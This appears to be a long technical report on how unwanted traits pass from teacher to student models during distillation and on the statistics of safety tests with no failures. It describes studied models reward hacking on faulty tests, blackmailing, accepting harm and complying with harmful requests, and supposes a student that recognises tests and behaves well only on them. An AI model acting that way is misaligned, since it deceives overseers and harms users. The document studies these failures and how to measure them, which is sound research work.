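Deleting data is easiest to justify when an exact test for the bad behaviour exists. In the coding environment of *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model can cheat only by tampering with a file, so comparing the file before and after detects every case. The paper recommends filtering the data once, before training, wherever such a test is feasible. Few traits are that easy to define, and a file comparison cannot detect, for example, an answer that makes a student slightly more inclined to play a villain.

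### How much of the data to replace

A developer who does not know which prompts matter can replace answers at random. If the weighted average fully explained the rise, replacing half the answers would remove half of it. That roughly fits date confusion in Google DeepMind's experiment, but a smaller share of Gemini answers was enough to produce blackmail, so replacing half of them at random would remove less than half of the blackmail.

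Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found the opposite curve for a related trait. They trained Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people when that helped it reach a business goal. They then had this teacher and an unaltered Qwen3-32B answer the same science and reasoning questions, and kept only the correct answers. They trained two smaller models on mixtures of the two sets of answers and measured how often each failed to avoid the harmful option in separate business scenarios.

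| Answers replaced | Qwen2.5-7B: rate | Share of rise left ($c$) | Granite-4.1-8B: rate | Share of rise left ($c$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 69.0% | 1 | 72.0% | 1 |
| 25% | 60.7% | 0.43 | 64.7% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.8% | 0.39 |
| 75% | 50.8% | −0.25 | 53.5% | −0.11 |
| 100% | 54.4% | 0 | 55.3% | 0 |

Replacing a quarter of the answers removed about half of the rise. The negative values are probably noise, since the students at 75% did not differ significantly from those at 100%. Held-out accuracy on the science questions did not change significantly with the mixture, so the students lost little skill from the cleaning. That may not hold when the replacement teacher is much weaker than the original.

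The three traits so far have different curves, and a developer could not have predicted each curve from the trait itself. The only reliable way to find out is to run a pilot with two or three mixtures.

### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

A filter can classify every final answer correctly and still let a trait through. The 2025 forum post *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment on reward hacking, which here means writing code to satisfy a faulty test instead of solving the problem. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one wrong test each, and a system prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests by any means. The model hacked in 28% of its answers.

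The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept only the honest solutions, and checked by hand for the few hacks the automatic judge had missed. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples, without the system prompt that encouraged hacking. Although every solution it had learned from was honest, the student hacked significantly more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the system prompt in the training examples, hacking fell.

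The reasoning that came before the code probably carried the trait. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. The researchers did not train a student on the code alone, which would have tested this.

Training on the same 146 examples also made GPT-4o hack more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often, hacked less, though still more than copies trained with the system prompt left in. No single value of $c$ can therefore describe the effect on all three students. Whether filtered data help or hurt depends partly on whether the student already behaves better or worse than the data teach it to.

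### Paraphrasing and removing tokens

Paraphrasing is meant to keep the teacher's content while discarding its wording. Tang and Yen tested it with the harm-accepting teacher and a harm-avoiding one. Without paraphrasing, Granite students of the two teachers differed by 23.5 percentage points in how often they avoided harm. The gap was 22.2 points when Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased the answers, 14.7 when Ministral-8B did, and 7.3 when Granite itself did.

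The paraphrasing model also affected the students' behaviour. Qwen students of the *unaltered* teacher avoided harm 14.5 points less often than the untrained student when Ministral paraphrased the answers, and 18.6 points more often when Granite did. This 33.1-point gap is larger than the 27.7-point gap between Qwen students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers without paraphrasing. A developer who paraphrases to remove one trait therefore needs to test whether the paraphrasing model has added others.

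Tang and Yen had more success with a narrower method. They looked for positions in each answer where the two teachers, given the same text so far, would choose different next tokens. These made up about 2% of positions and were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". They left the words in the text but excluded those positions from the training loss. With the same data and cleaning, the gap fell from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite ($c$ = 0.40) but only from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen ($c$ = 0.71). Excluding the same number of random positions did not noticeably help.

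Banning suspicious tokens while the teacher writes is less promising. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) told a model that it loved a certain animal or felt a certain emotion, then had it write lists of numbers, symbols or code. They found the character it overused most compared with a neutral model, banned it, and had the model write again. A teacher told that it loved slugs wrote 8 slightly too often as the second digit. When they banned that, it overused 3 as the third digit, and when they banned that too, it overused 8 as the third digit. Across two models, a new overused character appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format.

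Filtering can reduce what a student learns much more than it reduces the visible trace in the data. Under the widest ban, the number lists of a raven-loving and a snail-loving teacher were still 81% as different as before, but the measured transfer to students dropped to a quarter of its previous level. In another test, making the average size of the two teachers' numbers equal did not change transfer. Inspecting the cleaned data can therefore make the remaining transfer look larger or smaller than it is, and only retraining a student gives a usable value of $c$.

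Training the student further after distillation is an alternative to cleaning the data. Tang and Yen tried preference training, in which the student learns to favour the safer of two answers. All the students became safer, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unaltered teacher. The gap narrowed from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 safe answers made all four students less safe. Their harm avoidance fell below 8%, and they complied with about 60% or more of the harmful requests in a standard test, up from 7–21%.

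### Which explanations survive

Google DeepMind listed several reasons why a filter might fail. Together with the replication, their experiments exclude some of these for particular traits.

| Explanation | Where the evidence leaves it |
| --- | --- |
| The base model has the trait whatever the fine-tuning data | Excluded for date confusion and blackmail |
| The prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Excluded for the same two traits, but possible for Gemini's negative emotion |
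| The student comes to believe that it is the teacher | Excluded for negative emotion in the replication |
| Subliminal learning | Unlikely as the main cause |
| The filter misses mild examples | Open |
| The student picks up a broader character that includes the trait | Open |

The replication tested the third explanation by deleting every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student no longer identified itself as Gemma but showed as much negative emotion as before.

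Subliminal learning is unlikely to be the main cause of this transfer, though it may contribute a little. It is usually weak or absent between unrelated models, and the traits here passed between unrelated models, from Kimi and GLM to Gemini, from Gemma to Nemotron, and from Qwen to Llama.

The two open explanations are hard to separate because an answer in which the teacher enthusiastically plays a fictional role is both a mild example of whatever leads to blackmail and evidence of a character that likes to play roles. Under both explanations, deletion will fail if the remaining answers come from the same teacher. Date confusion changed smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, which the DeepMind team notes is mild evidence for the broader character. However, the three Gemini traits responded so differently to the same changes that one general "Gemini-ness" is unlikely to explain them all.

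These conclusions do not apply to every habit. In the Olmo experiments, students trained only on coding or only on reasoning problems developed many of the same conversational habits as students trained on everything. The base model had probably learned those habits already, and any fine-tuning as an assistant brought them out. Cleaning the fine-tuning data would not remove such habits.

### Cleaning in practice

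The experiments suggest doing the work in this order.

1. **Measure.** Train students on the uncleaned data with several seeds, along with control students of a trusted teacher, and measure their rates on the same prompts. If the rate doesn't rise above the controls', there is no inherited rise to remove. Measure the intended replacement teacher too.
2. **Replace answers.** Begin by replacing all of them in one trial run. If the trait survives, the prompts or the base model are responsible, and further work on the answers is wasted. If it disappears, try smaller groups of prompts that resemble the situation in which the trait appears, as role-play resembles the blackmail scenario.
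3. **Retrain** from the original base model, with the same settings and several seeds.
4. **Measure again** on new prompts, and include the replacement teacher's own faults in the test.

Anyone forecasting before retraining should assume that deletion leaves $c$ at 1, unless an exact test found the bad examples or the remaining data came from a different source. If the forecast without cleaning is 0.37% and the baseline is 0.1%, the forecast after deletion is still 0.37%. Replacement as effective as in the blackmail replication would lower it to 0.15%, but the value of $c$ in that replication comes from a student that misbehaved in a quarter of runs, and nobody has checked whether it holds for rare behaviour.

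All of this requires knowing which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method, STIFLE, that finds and prevents subliminal transfer without an advance description of the trait. It is aimed at teachers and students that share a base model, so it does not address the transfer between model families that made deletion fail here. In those cases, a developer still has to think of the trait before testing for it.

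## What happens over several generations of students

If each student inherits only part of its teacher's trait and then teaches the next student, it seems the trait should soon vanish. Suppose the first teacher always shows the trait and each student shows it at 55.6% of its teacher's rate. The tenth student's rate would be 0.556¹⁰, or about 0.28%.

Vo and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with a preference for owls. Their first-generation students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers, as in the example, but their tenth-generation students still did so in 21.1%, about 75 times the forecast.

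### Ten generations of owls

The researchers made three teachers by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 questions and answers, with an owl in every answer. Each teacher continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only the continuations made of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original Qwen model then trained on those numbers and generated new ones to train the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations. Because only the teachers saw text about owls, the trait could reach the students only through the numbers.

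Two tests measured the trait, both using 20 questions that ask the model to choose an animal. A keyword screen counted the answers that mentioned an owl. The original model mentioned no owls in 300 answers. An activation probe measured how far a student's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction that fine-tuning had moved the teachers'. To keep the probe independent, the direction for each chain came from the teachers of the other two chains.

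| | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that mention an owl | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Activation probe, relative to the teacher | 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The rate fell by 44% at the first step and by about 10% on average at each of the nine later steps. Only the first step changed the kind of training data, because the teacher learned from sentences about owls and its student learned from numbers. Any part of the owl preference that can't be passed on through numbers was probably lost at that step, so later students were copying only what had already been passed on that way once.

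The rate of bad behaviour also fell more slowly in later generations. Each generation kept on average about 86% of the previous one's rate between generations one and five, and 93% between generations five and ten.

### Why the losses might shrink

We would expect this if the trait fades faster on some questions than on others. Suppose each step keeps 70% of the rate on half the questions and 95% on the other half, with both halves starting at the same rate. The first step keeps 82.5% on average. After nine steps, the rate on the fast-fading half is close to zero, so the next step keeps about 93% of the average rate. The average rate after nine steps is 34% of its starting value, whereas raising 0.825 to the ninth power gives 18%. Whenever the share kept varies between questions in this way, raising the average share to a power forecasts too low a rate.

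The owl chains provide some evidence for this. The number of questions that got at least one owl answer fell from 16, 15 and 18 out of 20 in the first generation to 6, 7 and 9 in the tenth. On the questions that still got owl answers, the number of those answers fell more slowly than it would have if the trait had faded evenly. But this evidence is weak because each question had only three answers.

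The scale matters too. The probe fell much less than the rate did, and the two agree better in log-odds. If the original model's true rate is 0.1%, the tenth-generation students kept 78% of the first generation's rise in log-odds, compared with 77% of its probe score. (The original model's true rate could be as high as 1.3%, in which case the first figure would be 66%.)

#### The power law

The probe scores closely follow a power law, in which the score at generation $k$ is proportional to $k^{-0.11}$. When Vo and colleagues fitted the curve to the first seven generations, it predicted 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 for the next three, and the measured scores were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. Each doubling of the number of generations lowers the score by about 7%, so the score falls by about 7% from generation one to two but only about 1% from generation nine to ten. If the law continued to hold, the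 score would still be 0.45 at generation 100.

A power law keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, and this one would take roughly 500 generations to fall to half of the first student's score. Ten generations are too few to distinguish it from a curve that levels off. The power law also describes only the probe score. The rates of the behaviour itself are too noisy to favour any one curve. For those rates, the researchers compared steady exponential decay with decay towards a floor of 23%. The curve with the floor fitted slightly better, but the measured rate at generation ten was already below 23%.

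The forecasts below all start from the same experiment. The power law for behaviour is a curve drawn through the rates at generations one and ten.

| Assumption about the rate | Generation 10 | Generation 30 | Generation 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every step keeps 55.6% | 0.28% | <0.001% | <0.001% |
| Exponential decay, fitted to generations 1–10 | 22% | 3.4% | 0.005% |
| Power law | 21% | 13% | 8% |
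| Decay to a floor | 25% | 23% | 23% |

The last three rows are close at generation ten and differ by a factor of several thousand at generation 100. A forecast for a few more generations is reasonable, but a forecast for 100 depends almost entirely on which curve is chosen.

#### The chain that died out

These numbers come from one harmless trait in one 7-billion-parameter model, and the researchers hand-picked two of the three teachers. Each student gave only 60 answers. The three tenth-generation students mentioned owls in 12, 11 and 15 answers respectively, and the 95% interval for the first student's rate runs from about 7% to 35%.

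A fourth chain lost the trait at the first step. Its teacher mentioned owls as reliably as the other teachers did, but it usually answered the number task with text, so only 444 of its 30,000 outputs passed the filter. The first student mentioned owls in 2 of 60 answers, about the original model's rate on those questions. The shortage of data alone may explain this. When the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to 444 examples, its students' rate fell from 37% to 4%.

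The amount of data only partly explains such differences. In another comparison, with 4,467 examples each, students of one teacher mentioned owls in 15% of answers, and the student of another teacher did so in 1 of 60 answers. An average over chains can therefore mislead in the same way as an average over training runs.

### A trait that disappears with the system prompt

Vo and colleagues trained every student under Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen and a helpful assistant. When they replaced this prompt with an empty one, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls.

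| System prompt | Answers that mention an owl, by chain | Questions with a positive probe score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen's default | 12, 11 and 15 of 60 | 20 of 20 in each chain |
| Empty | 0, 0 and 0 of 60 | 20 of 20 in each chain |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1, 0 and 2 of 60 | 20 of 20 in each chain |

The keyword screen had not stopped working, because the original teachers still mentioned owls in 75–87% of answers under the empty prompt. Nor did the silence develop over the ten generations. Under the empty prompt, the first-generation students together mentioned owls in 2 of 180 answers and the fifth-generation students in 1 of 180. Yet when the fifth-generation students wrote numbers under the default prompt, they passed the trait on, and it was still there five generations later. A developer who tested a model only with an empty prompt could have judged it clean and then used it as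 a teacher. (Zero in 60 answers also leaves room for a true rate of a few per cent.)

Nief and colleagues found the same dependence in single-step experiments. Students trained under Qwen's default prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers under that prompt, but in at most 13.1% under an empty one. When a prompt naming ChatGPT replaced the default during training, one student's rate was 97.9% under the ChatGPT prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's.

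Their explanation is that the student attaches the trait to words that appear in every training example. They switched the student's LoRA matrices on and off at individual words. Most of the preference for cats or eagles remained when the matrices were on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and it largely disappeared when they were on everywhere except that word.

Harmful behaviour can similarly depend on context, at least when it appears openly in the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When a fifth of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% with a system prompt to format answers as Python strings. The model had learned to misbehave mainly in contexts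 that resembled the code.

#### Steering the original model

A positive probe score does not prove that a student still prefers owls. Vo and colleagues built a decoy direction from the difference between two sets of prompts about dolphins, and the students scored positive on that too. The chain that died out also scored positive on the main probe under the default prompt, at 15–18% of its teacher's score.

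They therefore tried adding the change to a model that had never had the trait. For each tenth-generation student, they measured, under the default prompt, the average difference between its activations and the original model's. They then added this difference to the original model's activations while it answered questions. At the strongest dose in their main results, the model mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers under the default prompt and 18.9% under the empty one. The same procedure with a student from the chain where the trait died out, or from a control chain that never had it, produced no mentions of owls.

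The tenth-generation students gave no owl answers without a system prompt, but they had changed in a way that can produce such answers in that setting. This is much better evidence than the probe score alone. It does not show that the students would start mentioning owls under an empty prompt in ordinary use, because the researchers measured the difference under the default prompt and added it at a strength close to that of the activations.

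The method could help a developer who no longer has the first teacher, because it needs only the student and the original model, whereas the probe needs the teachers. But the developer must still know which behaviour to look for in the steered model's answers.

### When traits hold steady or grow

A trait can last through many generations with little loss when the training data can show it directly. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call "bliss". They trained each model on its predecessor's ordinary answers to requests for advice. As in the owl experiment, each generation usually started again from the original model. A judge model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, so these results are not rates.

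Most traits faded or held steady. With enough examples, the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 generations without growing. In 12 of 270 runs that trained on free-form documents, a trait was amplified, which the researchers defined as a rise of at least 15 points over the first trained model in the fourth generation or later.

In the runs that trained on answers to users, amplification was very sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but fell to almost nothing with 26. When Roe and colleagues repeated amplifying runs with new seeds, 43 of 170 amplified again if they kept the same first model, but only 1 of 170 did if they retrained it too. The amplified models also tended to become incoherent, and one answered almost entirely in emojis.

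Amplification was much more reliable with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones, and continued training from the latest weights each time. Bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Sentences became much shorter in some runs, but the answers stayed fairly coherent in most, so a developer could not rely on obviously incoherent answers as a warning.

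Restarting from the original model in each generation removed nearly all of this growth. But continuing from the latest weights was not enough to cause it, since a model trained repeatedly on its own documents without restarting showed no clear amplification. The reliable growth came from carrying the weights forward while repeatedly pushing the model away from its original behaviour.

A trait can grow even when the first teacher barely has it. In recursive self-distillation, a model learns to answer as it would have if the prompt had contained some extra text, and the updated model then becomes the teacher for the next round. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, used the single word "Excellent" as the extra text. They trained Qwen3 14B on 20 harmful requests, all of which it refused or answered safely at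 first, with or without the extra word. On a separate test, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%.

The researchers think that the word slightly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and that repeated training amplifies the change. The extra text "Do not help with my request" did not have this effect. Randomly generated harmless requests did not cause the problem either, but harmless requests that the researchers chose for the purpose did. No transfer ratio below 1 could have predicted the 97%. That figure is closer to a worst case than a typical result, because it comes from the stage of training at which held-out tests showed the most harmful compliance, excluding stages where the model had begun to produce nonsense.

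OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example from released products. ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often over several model releases, partly because a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favoured answers with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which makes a mention about 78 times as likely in a Nerdy response as in any other. The habit also spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI found many goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded outputs become training data and strengthen the habit, but it did not measure how much of the growth came from the reward and how much from reusing outputs.

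### Forecasting a chain

A forecast should treat the first step separately and let the share kept change afterwards. If every generation restarts from the same original model, the rate at generation $n$ is

$$s_n = s_0 + (s_1 - s_0)\, r_1 r_2 \cdots r_{n-1}$$

where $s_0$ is the baseline rate, $s_1$ is the first student's rate, and $r_k$ is the share of the rise above baseline that survives from generation $k$ to the next. For the owl chains, $s_0$ is about zero and $s_1$ is 55.6%. Four steps at 0.86 and five at 0.93 give 21%.

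In the earlier example of a rare behaviour, the teacher's rate is 1%, the baseline is 0.1% and the first student's rate is 0.37%. If the later steps kept as much of the excess over the baseline as they did for owls, the rate at generation ten would be 0.20%. If every step kept only 0.3 of the excess, as the first did, the rate would be back at the baseline by then. Nobody has measured these shares for a rare or harmful behaviour, so the 0.20% is only an illustration.

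The formula includes the baseline because a chain of restarts need not end at zero. The main result of research on iterated learning, in which each learner teaches the next, is that a chain of idealised learners using Bayes' rule converges to what they were inclined to believe before any teaching (described in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, 2024). If that carries over to distillation and the original model has a 2% rate, the rate in a chain would move back towards 2%, even if the first teacher had a rate of 0.1%. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that slightly longer training in each generation can prevent this kind of loss, so the losses may change if a developer uses more data each time.

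A developer should not use the formula with shares from restarted chains if the weights carry over between generations and training keeps rewarding or favouring the trait. $r_k$ can then exceed 1, and the developer needs to measure each new model. Even with restarts, measuring the first three or four students is far more informative than measuring one, because it takes two students to estimate a single later share and at least three to see whether it is changing. Those tests should include both the system prompt used in training and the one planned for deployment.

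## What a test with no failures shows

A score of 0 out of 60, like those of the owl students without a system prompt, is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. The calculation behind that figure is short. If a student misbehaves with probability $p$ on each test, and the tests are independent, it passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

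$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small rates $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, and its usual source is a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the Journal of the American Medical Association, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. The true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a larger series and 12 in 100 for a smaller one.

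### Zero failures in 300

For 300 clean tests, the rule gives an upper limit of 1.0%. The exact two-sided interval gives 1.2% for the same result, because it allows a 2.5% error at each end and its upper limit therefore solves $(1-p)^{300} = 0.025$. Wilson's interval, a common approximation, gives 1.3%, since its upper limit for zero failures is $z^2/(n+z^2)$ with $z = 1.96$. These differences rarely matter, but the textbook formula of the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is unsuitable here because it gives 0% ± 0%.

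The 95% means that a student with a failure rate above 1% would fail at least once in about 95% or more of such tests. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular student's rate is below 1%. That chance also depends on what we knew before testing.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much prior knowledge can matter. In their example, none of 167 patients has a serious reaction to a new X-ray contrast agent, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If we expect the new agent to be similar, and start out 95% sure that its rate is below 0.75%, the limit after the trial is 0.11%. The starting assumption alone makes the limit 16 times lower. For a distilled student, that assumption would have to come from a transfer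 forecast, and such forecasts are too uncertain to justify lowering the limit much.

The table gives the approximate number of tests needed to rule out a given rate.

| Rate to rule out | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
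| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |

Public safety benchmarks are large enough only for the first row. The largest of the eight that Kaur (2026) reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* had 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 answers would show no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time.

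A test with no failures is also weak evidence that cleaning the data has halved a low rate. Kaur calculates that a model with a 0.1% failure rate is 77% as likely to pass all 520 prompts as a model with a 0.05% rate.

### Small rises over a baseline

Most students have a baseline rate above zero, so the developer has to detect a rise, which takes far more tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$ at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

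$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

outputs from the student and the same number from the control.

| Baseline rate | Student 10% higher | Student 50% higher | Student twice as high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 163,000 | 7,700 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 1.6 million | 78,000 | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 16 million | 785,000 | 235,000 |

If the baseline is zero, about 3,000 tests with no failures are enough to rule out a rise of 0.1 percentage points. Detecting the same rise from a 1% baseline takes 163,000 outputs from both the student and the control. The control's own failures cause most of the difficulty, so it helps to choose prompts on which the control almost never misbehaves but the teacher does. A developer who tests many students can also measure the control once, very precisely, and reuse the result. With a 1% baseline, each student then needs only about 80,000 outputs.

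### When the judge makes mistakes

People can't read tens of thousands of outputs, so another language model usually judges them. For rare behaviour, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real cases. Suppose a student misbehaves in 0.05% of outputs, and the judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless outputs.

| | Outputs | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless | 99,950 | 500 |
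| Total | 100,000 | 550 |

The measured rate is 0.55%, which is 11 times the true rate, and only one in 11 flagged outputs is actually bad. A student that misbehaved twice as often would have a measured rate of 0.60%. Telling these two students apart would take about 360,000 outputs from each, compared with 47,000 if the judge made no mistakes.

The developer could subtract the judge's error rate, but would need to know it very precisely. If the error rate was 0.5% and the developer believed it was 0.45%, they would estimate a true rate of 0.10%, twice the right answer. If they believed it was 0.55%, they would estimate zero. People would have to check about 76,000 harmless outputs to measure the error rate to within 0.05 percentage points. Reading the 550 flagged outputs is much less work.

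Reading flagged outputs is worthwhile even in small tests. When an independent researcher who replicated Google DeepMind's work tested a small Llama student for blackmail, the judge flagged one output in a batch of 30. In that output, the student was writing as a different character in the scenario, who was threatening his mistress.

Reading the flagged outputs doesn't reveal what the judge missed. If someone reads 1,000 unflagged outputs and finds nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% for the rate of missed cases, which is six times the true rate in this example. A better check is to mix known bad outputs into the judge's workload and count how many it catches. If it catches 80%, then 300 clean tests count as only 240, and the upper limit rises from 1.0% to 1.2%.

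Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases. In *The First Positive* (2000), Smith, Winkler and Fryback discuss a screening programme for certain metabolic disorders. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her suspected disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. They calculate that if the test never gave false positives, she certainly had the disorder, but if it gave one false positive per 13,000 healthy babies, the chance was only 4.9%.

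Assuming a high error rate as a precaution can hide real problems. When Winkler and colleagues use the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, they get a 1.8% chance that the baby was ill, well below their best estimate of 5.3%. Likewise, a developer who assumes that the judge wrongly flags many responses will dismiss real failures.

### Tests that do not resemble real use

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the student's rate of bad behaviour only for prompts like those in the test. If the test leaves out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, and the student misbehaves on all such requests, it will misbehave on at least 1% of real requests, however many tests it passes.

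Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with about 9,000 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This is a problem for anyone using the benchmarks to predict how a model behaves in ordinary conversations. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur had no large collection of attacks to compare them with.

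Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Many test sets also consist of variations on a few templates, so their prompts aren't independent. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1.0% to about 3.4%.

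Testing each prompt only once can also miss failures. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

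Some of these may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests by error alone. The Olmo result suggests that this judge makes fewer mistakes. If it made them equally often on every request, its error rate on Olmo's answers could be at most about one in 50,000.

A clean test shows even less if the student can tell when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well on those. Then only 30 of 300 clean tests show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and its rate of bad behaviour in such situations could be as high as 9.5%. If it recognises every test, adding more of the same kind won't help. A similar problem can arise without deception, since a missing system prompt was enough to hide the owl preference.

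### One clean student

Dang and colleagues' 3B student had no failures in 500 trials, which puts an upper limit of 0.6% on its failure rate for those tasks. The limit is correct for that student, but it would have been a very bad forecast for the other two students trained with the same recipe, which both had failure rates above 20%.

When a claim is about the recipe, each student counts as one test. If the only student tested is clean, the exact version of the rule gives an upper limit of 95% for the share of runs that produce a student with the trait. If three students are tested and all are clean, the limit is still 63%.

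### Positive controls

The researcher who replicated the blackmail result also looked for a teacher with date confusion. Eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models each summarised 64 documents dated 2026, and a judge read their reasoning and answers. The judge found no doubts about the year in any of the 512 responses, which would put the upper limit on the group's rate at 0.6%.

The researcher then ran the same test on three newer Gemini models, the family in which Google DeepMind had found the habit. They too scored 0 out of 64. Either these particular models did not have the habit, or the test could not bring it out. The first eight results are therefore weak evidence that those models lack it, and the researcher dropped the trait from the study.

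The newer models were meant to serve as a positive control, a model expected to fail the test. Kaur gives a formula for how much a clean result is worth. Suppose each trial brings out the behaviour with probability $q_1$ in a bad model and $q_0$ in an acceptable one. Then $n$ clean trials multiply the odds that the model is bad by

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

If the test never brings out the behaviour in either kind of model, $n$ clean trials leave the odds that the model is bad unchanged, however large $n$ is. If each trial has a 90% chance of bringing out the behaviour in a bad model and a 10% chance in a good one, a single clean trial cuts those odds to a ninth. If the chances are 90% and 85%, it cuts them only to two-thirds, although the test catches bad models just as often. Kaur also warns against counting every message from a skilled tester as a separate trial. If the tester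 adapts each message to the previous answer, the whole session is one trial.

The developer already has the teacher and can use it as a positive control, but if the teacher misbehaves most of the time, catching it doesn't show that the test can detect a weak version of the trait. A more useful control is a student deliberately trained to misbehave at about the rate the developer wants to rule out. If that student also passes, the developer should fix the test before drawing any conclusion from a result with no failures. Even this control can mislead if the real student recognises the test and the control does not.

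### Cheaper ways to measure rare behaviour

Three million tests is a lot to run on one student, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare probabilities from fewer samples. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave small language models random text of various kinds and estimated how often each model's top choice for the next token would be a particular token. They picked tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they knew from running about 4 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to be of any use on most of these tokens.

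The best methods used importance sampling. The researcher samples from an altered distribution $Q$ in which the rare event is common, then gives each hit a weight that corrects for the alteration:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{hits}}\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

$P(x)$ is the probability of sample $x$ under the original distribution, and $Q(x)$ is its probability under the altered one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples drawn from $Q$ are hits, and each hit is 10,000 times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$. The estimated rate under $P$ is 0.1 divided by 10,000, or one in 100,000.

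Importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution, works only if that distribution triggers the rare behaviour in the same ways as the original. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried fitting a curve to the model's internal activations and extrapolating to the rare behaviour, which requires no examples of it. This was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. Their setting was much simpler than a real safety test, since the inputs were random tokens and the behaviour was a single output token.

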